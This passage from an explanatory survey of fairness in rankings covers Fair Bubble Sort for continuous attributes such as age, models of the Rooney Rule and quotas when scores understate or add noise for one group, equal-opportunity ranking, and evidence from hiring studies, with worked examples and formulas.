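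Group and individual fairness measures also disagree. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested whether measures of fairness between individual users could replace measures of fairness between groups of users. It counted two measures as agreeing if their orderings of the recommenders had a rank correlation above 0.9. No individual measure consistently agreed with any group measure, and the closest match had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79.

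### Fair Bubble Sort and continuous attributes

Most of these measures need categories, which are a poor fit for a continuous trait such as age. With a cut-off at 40, people aged 39 and 41 belong to different groups, while those aged 41 and 65 belong to the same one. Suppose a ranking lists people aged 25, 41, 65 and 39, in that order. The under-40s rank higher in two of the four mixed pairs, so the ranking has perfect pairwise parity, but the younger person ranks higher in four of the six pairs overall.

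Fair Bubble Sort avoids the cut-off by extending pairwise parity to every pair whose ages differ. Ferrara and colleagues define

τ = (pairs in which the lower-placed person is older − pairs in which that person is younger)/all pairs

fairness = 1 − |τ|

so the four-person list has a fairness of 0.67. As with sex, the algorithm swaps neighbours until the list reaches the user's minimum, ψ. It can swap any two neighbours whose order belongs to the more common kind, and it stops once the difference between the two counts is at most (1 − ψ) times the number of pairs, or as close to zero as an even or odd total allows. One swap of the 41- and 65-year-olds gives the four-person list a fairness of 1.

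The algorithm can always find neighbours to swap until it finishes. If no neighbours were in the more common order, the list would contain no such pairs at all, so that order could not be the more common one. The algorithm also reverses as few pairs as possible. Any reordering can be broken down into swaps of neighbours, one for each pair that ends up reversed. Each swap changes the difference between the counts by at most two, so every acceptable ranking needs at least as many reversals as the algorithm makes.

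Many rankings can share that minimum. Balancing the eight applicants by sex, for example, can produce the table's fourth ranking, which puts o, with 4 points, above e, with 10, and still has men in the first two places. A second version of the algorithm weights each reversed pair by its score gap and always makes the swap with the smallest gap. Its four swaps have gaps of 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, a total of 8 instead of 13, and it selects b, c, d and f for interview.

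This weighted version isn't always optimal. Ferrara and colleagues proved that its cost approaches at most 1.21 times the minimum as lists grow. Their proof applies only when complete fairness is required, the scores are evenly spaced and follow the attribute perfectly, and the list length is a power of two. They conjecture that with evenly spaced scores the cost is always less than twice the minimum. In 699,282 small cases with known optimal answers, the cost was at most 1.46 times the minimum.

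They then compared the weighted version with methods that cut the attribute into equal-sized groups: DetConstSort with two to ten groups, FA*IR with two, and alternation between the upper and lower halves. The data came from COMPAS, German credit records, law students, and crime statistics for American communities. Initial fairness ranged from 0.56 for the communities to 0.98 for the credit records. On all four datasets, Fair Bubble Sort reached the same fairness at a lower cost.

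This result partly reflects the choice of measures. Ferrara and colleagues judged every method by the correlation that Fair Bubble Sort limits and the distance it tries to minimise, while the other methods aimed for proportional shares in prefixes of the ranking. The comparison shows that dividing an attribute into groups is an inefficient way to reduce this correlation, but not which method gives older applicants a fairer share of the top places.

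When Ferrara and colleagues chose swaps by their effect on discounted utility, the top 10 and top 100 places kept essentially all of that utility. This is good for the user, but it means that either people with nearly equal scores changed places or most of the correction happened further down the ranking. If an employer interviews ten people, an older applicant gains little from moving from 300th place to 250th.

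Zero correlation can also hide a pattern. In a ranking of people aged 40, 50, 30, 20 and 60, the older person ranks higher in five pairs and the younger person in the other five. The ranking therefore counts as perfectly fair, even though the youngest and oldest people come last. Ferrara and colleagues checked for this problem with measures that can detect more complicated relationships. On the three datasets that were far from fair at the start, these measures also fell as the fairness requirement rose. That is reassuring for those datasets but doesn't guarantee the same result on others. Their method handles only one attribute at a time and doesn't consider repeated rankings.

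### Choosing a measure

Measures differ in which advantages they count as unfair, and the right choice depends on how people will use the list. If the university interviews four people together, only the number of women among them matters, and a pairwise measure mostly reflects differences that affect nobody. If moving up one place on a waiting list always shortens the wait by a week, each place is worth the same, so pairwise parity fits well. A search site should use a measure based on attention if it can estimate how far its users scroll. A university that chose its measure only after seeing the rankings could defend any of the last three in the table.

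Some methods accept any fairness measure. One, proposed by Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, is for committees that can't agree on how to weight their criteria. It simulates many sets of weights and gives more influence to those that produce fairer rankings. The paper tries three measures: parity in the top k, rKL, and a similar measure from LinkedIn. All three compare group shares in prefixes of the ranking, so good results on them are weak evidence that the rankings would also do well on measures based on attention or pairs.

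## When scores understate one group

Whichever fairness measure a university chooses, it will want to know how much value it would lose by making its list fairer. If evaluators mark one group down, a loss calculated from observed scores can be misleading. The loss that matters is in true utility, the total actual value of the selected people to the university.

### One reserved place

In 2002 the US National Football League began requiring its teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. Many companies have since adopted versions of this policy, known as the Rooney Rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, asked when such a rule makes the shortlist better as well as more diverse.

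In their model, there are r minority applicants for every majority applicant, and everyone's potential comes from the same distribution. A committee sees the majority's potential correctly but divides the minority's by a bias factor β > 1. It shortlists the k people with the highest apparent potential. If they all come from the majority, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked of them with the best minority candidate, who looked worse to the committee but may have more potential.

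The outcome depends on how potential is distributed. Kleinberg and Raghavan mostly use a power law, in which the probability that someone's potential is at least t is t^−(1+δ). Its tail is heavy, so a few people far exceed everyone else, as with scientists' citation counts. The smaller δ is, the further ahead the best people are.

Suppose the committee is so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority one. With two interviews, the rule swaps the second-best majority candidate for the best minority candidate. If the best majority candidate is worth z on average, the second-best is worth z · δ/(1+δ), and the best minority candidate is worth about z · r^(1/(1+δ)). The rule therefore raises expected true utility when

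r > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

With δ at 1, the second-best majority candidate is worth half as much as the best. The best candidate in a group a quarter the size of the majority is also worth half as much, so the rule improves the selection if the minority is more than a quarter as large as the majority. With δ at 0.1, the minority only needs to be more than 7% as large. Heavy tails put a wide gap between the best and second-best candidates in a group, so the best candidate in a much smaller group is often better than the second-best in the larger one.

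For less extreme bias, let c = r · β^−(1+δ). In a large pool with two interviews, the rule raises expected true utility exactly when

r^(1/(1+δ)) · [1 − (1 + 1/c)^(−δ/(1+δ)) · (1 + δ/((1+δ)(1+c)))] > (δ/(1+δ)) · (1+c)^(−1−δ/(1+δ))

The left side reflects the potential of the minority candidates whom the rule brings in, and the right side reflects that of the majority candidates they replace. With δ at 1, the condition gives these thresholds:

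| Minority applicants per majority applicant | Bias factor above which the rule helps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 or fewer | None |

In this model, more bias always strengthens the case for the rule, but heavier tails sometimes weaken it. With r = 0.3 and β = 10, the rule raises utility when δ = 1 but lowers it when δ = 0.5, which gives a heavier tail. Candidates' potentials are further apart in the heavier tail, so a tenfold bias changes their order less often, and a minority candidate who misses the shortlist is more likely to be weaker than the candidate they would replace.

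### How much bias would justify interviewing f

Reserving one place for women doesn't change which of the eight applicants are selected, because one woman, d, is already on the list. Reserving two places replaces e (10 points) with f (8 points). If women's true scores are β times their observed scores, f's true score is 8β, so the swap raises true utility when β is above 1.25.

A factor of 1.4 would explain the whole three-point gap between the men's and women's averages. Applicant d would then be worth 15.4 and f 11.2. The exchange would raise true utility from 51.4 to 52.6, a gain of 2.3%, compared with a 4.3% loss on the observed scores.

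The decision depends on whether bias explains more than roughly two-thirds of the gap, rather than all of it. If bias scales women's scores down, the exchange breaks even at a correction factor of 1.25, which raises the women's average by 1.9 points, or 63% of the gap. If bias instead takes the same number of points from every woman, the exchange breaks even at two points, or 67%.

### From one place to a whole ranking

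Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extended the model to full rankings with a minimum count for each group in every prefix. They proved that some set of minimums recovers the best true utility whatever the bias factors. These minimums are each group's counts in the true ranking. They work because this kind of bias never changes the order among people with the same group memberships, so once each group has the right number of places, the right individuals fill them.

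A university can't apply this result directly because it doesn't know the true ranking. But if two groups' true values come from the same distribution, each group's expected share of every prefix of the true ranking equals its share of the pool. This suggests a proportional minimum, which doesn't depend on β. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Celis and colleagues proved that a proportional minimum recovers nearly all the true utility in long lists.

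For example, suppose an employer chooses 100 people from 500 men and 500 women with values of this kind. The best 100 people have an average total value of 95.0. If evaluators cut every woman's score by 30%, the 100 highest scores will almost certainly all belong to men, and the average total falls to 89.9. Choosing the best 50 of each sex raises it to 94.9.

The researchers tested proportional and other minimums for women on the Indian engineering exam marks that Cai also used. They treated the marks as true values and simulated bias by dividing women's marks by two or four. In each trial, they ranked 100 people from a pool of 1,000. Minimums up to women's share of the pool raised true utility, and the best minimum recovered nearly all of it. Heavy-tailed citation counts gave similar results.

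In another test, they assumed that women's marks understated their ability by exactly the gap between men's and women's average marks. Women were 25% of the candidates, but the best minimum share of women among those selected was 15%, and minimums above 19.4% gave worse results than having no minimum. Women's marks were less spread out than men's, so a smaller share of women than of men reached the very top even after the correction. A proportional minimum can therefore be too strict even when the groups have equal average ability.

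An employer may have several biased rankings instead of one set of scores. *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (Boehmer, Celis and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the unbiased rankings would be independent draws from one distribution and that bias distorts each in a limited way. Under these assumptions, with enough rankings, requiring a fixed minimum from the disadvantaged group produces a nearly optimal selection.

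The number of rankings needed depends on how the employer combines them. With the Borda count, which awards points for every position, the number grows polynomially with the number of candidates. Counting only first choices can require exponentially many rankings, because bias can keep women out of first place in almost every ranking, leaving very little information about which women are best.

### Scores that are less precise for one group

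Scores can also distort a selection even if they aren't too low on average. If an employer knows less about one group, that group's scores may scatter more widely around their true values. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models each score as true quality plus random error. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, but the errors are larger in one.

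When an employer selects less than half the pool by score, the group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places, because large positive errors put more of its members near the top. Emelianov and colleagues proved that, in a large pool, selecting the same proportion of each group raises the average true quality of those selected, unless the employer selects exactly half the pool, in which case it makes no difference.

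In one of their examples, quality has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 3 in one group, which makes up 40% of the pool, and 0.2 in the other. Their formulas give these results for an employer who selects 10% of the pool:

| Selection rule | Selected from noisy group | Selected from precise group | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 23% | 1% | 1.57 |
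| Same proportion of each group | 10% | 10% | 2.25 |
| Highest expected quality | 0.1% | 17% | 2.47 |

The last rule requires knowing how noisy each group's scores are. The employer moves every score towards the average according to

expected quality = average + (score − average) · V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the errors. This rule selects the best people on average, but it almost excludes the noisy group. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), Emelianov and colleagues proved that a quota can't raise this employer's expected utility, though they also put a limit on how much it can lower it.

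When the minority's scores are noisier, a quota can help either group, depending on how the employer uses the scores. Selecting equal proportions of each group reduces the number of minority candidates selected if the employer would otherwise sort by score, but increases it if the employer would otherwise discount noisy scores.

In a test that added artificial errors to the Indian exam marks, selecting equal proportions of men and women raised true utility by up to about 30% when women's scores were much noisier. When the errors were similar for both sexes, it lowered utility by about 2% in small selections, because more men had high marks.

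Imprecision alone gives the university no reason to interview f. Suppose the men's scores are exact and half the variance in the women's scores is error. Moving the women's scores halfway towards the overall average of 9 raises f only from 8 to 8.5, still below e, and lowers d from 11 to 10, level with e.

### Equal-opportunity ranking

Rastogi and Joachims (2024) argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* that a group shouldn't lose opportunities because a model has less information about its members. In their setting, the ranking only determines whose files people read, and the readers then recognise who is qualified.

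In one example, a college has 500 places. A model gives 1,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and another 9,000 a 1% chance. It can't tell the 2,000 minority applicants apart, so it gives each a 10% chance. About 200 of them are qualified, but if staff read the files from the highest probability down, they fill all 500 places before reaching any minority applicants.

Equal-opportunity ranking requires every prefix to contain the same expected share of each group's qualified members. If p(i) is candidate i's probability of being qualified, the share for group g in the first k places is

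S(g, k) = (sum of p(i) over members of g in the first k places) / (sum of p(i) over all members of g)

Exact equality is rarely possible, so the definition allows a small gap between groups. To fill its 500 places this way, the college would read about 462 majority files and admit about 416 of those applicants, and read about 840 minority files and admit about 84. Reading in order of probability would take about 556 files, so the fairer ranking more than doubles the number of files the college must read.

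The algorithm sorts each group by probability and repeatedly adds the next person from whichever group would leave the smaller gap. In one example, four people in each of two groups are expected to qualify for a medical trial. The top candidate has a probability of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Adding the first person from A would create a gap of 0.9/4, and adding the first from B would create a gap of 0.6/4, so the algorithm starts with B. It then adds one person from A, one from B and another from A.

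Rastogi and Joachims proved that the gap never exceeds the average of those two opening gaps, which is 0.19 here. When the gap is zero at a given selection size, no equally fair selection of that size contains more qualified people on average.

They compared the method with others on 61 simulated candidates, whose probabilities of being qualified were near 0 or 1 in one group and less certain in the other. In the table, unfairness is the total gap over all prefixes, and effectiveness is the total improvement over random order in finding qualified people.

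| Method | Unfairness, large difference in certainty | Unfairness, small difference | Effectiveness, large difference | Effectiveness, small difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity ranking | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| Proportional representation | 11.1 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| FA*IR | 13.3 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 9.2 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
| Sorted by probability | 15.4 | 2.6 | 12.1 | 14.6 |

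The low unfairness is unsurprising, because the algorithm minimises the same gap at each step. The effectiveness results are more informative. Compared with sorting by probability, the algorithm lost only 14% of effectiveness when the groups differed most in certainty, and almost none when they were similarly certain. The gap also stayed close to zero on American census data, where the researchers checked predictions of who earned more than $50,000 against actual incomes.

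They also compared Amazon's own brands with others in the company's search results. At some depths, the results seemed to favour Amazon's brands. But they had to use a substitute for Amazon's relevance model, so they don't treat this as conclusive evidence of unfairness.

Equal-opportunity ranking doesn't correct for evaluators who understate a group's ability. It requires accurate probabilities within each group and readers who judge every file correctly. If the model was trained on past decisions that undervalued women, it will underestimate how many women are qualified, and the method will give them too few places.

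### When the bias is unknown or absent

Few employers know their own bias factor. A proportional minimum doesn't require it, but whether the minimum raises utility still depends on it. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the factor from past hires. If the minority made up a share s of those hired, one per year from similar pools, the estimate satisfies

β^(1+δ) = r · (1 − s)/s

If both groups have the same number of applicants and the group with understated scores gets 20% of the hires, β is 2 when δ is 1 but only 1.41 when δ is 3. The model also assumes that both groups have the same distribution of potential, so the estimate attributes the entire shortfall to bias.

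That assumption is a mathematical form of the belief that "we are all equal". Kleinberg and Raghavan defend it as the first case to understand, and say that real differences between groups often appear small compared with the effects of bias. This is a reasonable starting point for a theory, but an employer who doubts the assumption can't use the theorem to settle the question.

If the scores are accurate, requiring a minimum number of people from one group cannot raise utility and may lower it. In simulations by Celis and colleagues, the loss was small unless the minimum was very strict. The loss may be larger when a university chooses four people from eight, because it has fewer close substitutes than an employer choosing 100 from 1,000.

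More bias may not always strengthen the case for a constraint. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) reports hiring simulations in which requiring equal selection rates could reduce efficiency when bias was very high, even with utility measured by true quality.

Another option is to correct the scores directly. Celis and colleagues argue that training people to avoid bias has had limited success, and that rescaling scores requires a good estimate of β. An evaluator who discriminates deliberately could also defeat rescaling by giving one group even lower scores. A minimum count would still keep that group on the shortlist, but the evaluator can still refuse to hire anyone from it. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers whether panels become less biased as they see the abilities of more minority candidates.

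### Evidence from hiring

Black coaches' share of NFL head coaching jobs rose from 6% to 22% between 2002 and 2006, according to figures cited by Celis and colleagues. The rise is consistent with the Rooney Rule working, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the rule or whether teams hired better coaches.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used records of about 800,000 applications to eight American technology companies. They trained models to reproduce the decisions of recruiters and hiring managers, then simulated shortlists with equal numbers of women and men for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants and 50% of the shortlists, but only 41% of those who passed the first interview, and 36% for engineering and technical jobs.

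This drop can happen even if managers are unbiased. An equal shortlist sets a lower bar for women when fewer of them apply. If the manager looks for the same qualities as the screening algorithm, the women who benefited from the lower bar are likely to rank below the men again. In the researchers' model, the equal shortlist has no effect on who gets hired if the algorithm's and manager's scores agree perfectly, and leads to equal numbers of hires if the scores are unrelated. The average correlation in the data was 0.43.

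Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend screening for qualities that managers tend to overlook. In their simulations, this raised women's share of hires without a substantial loss of estimated quality. The study is good evidence of how much of a shortlist's gender balance remains after the next stage of hiring. But it can't show whether women's original scores were too low, because the records contain managers' decisions, not later job performance, and the theoretical model assumes that neither stage understates women's ability.
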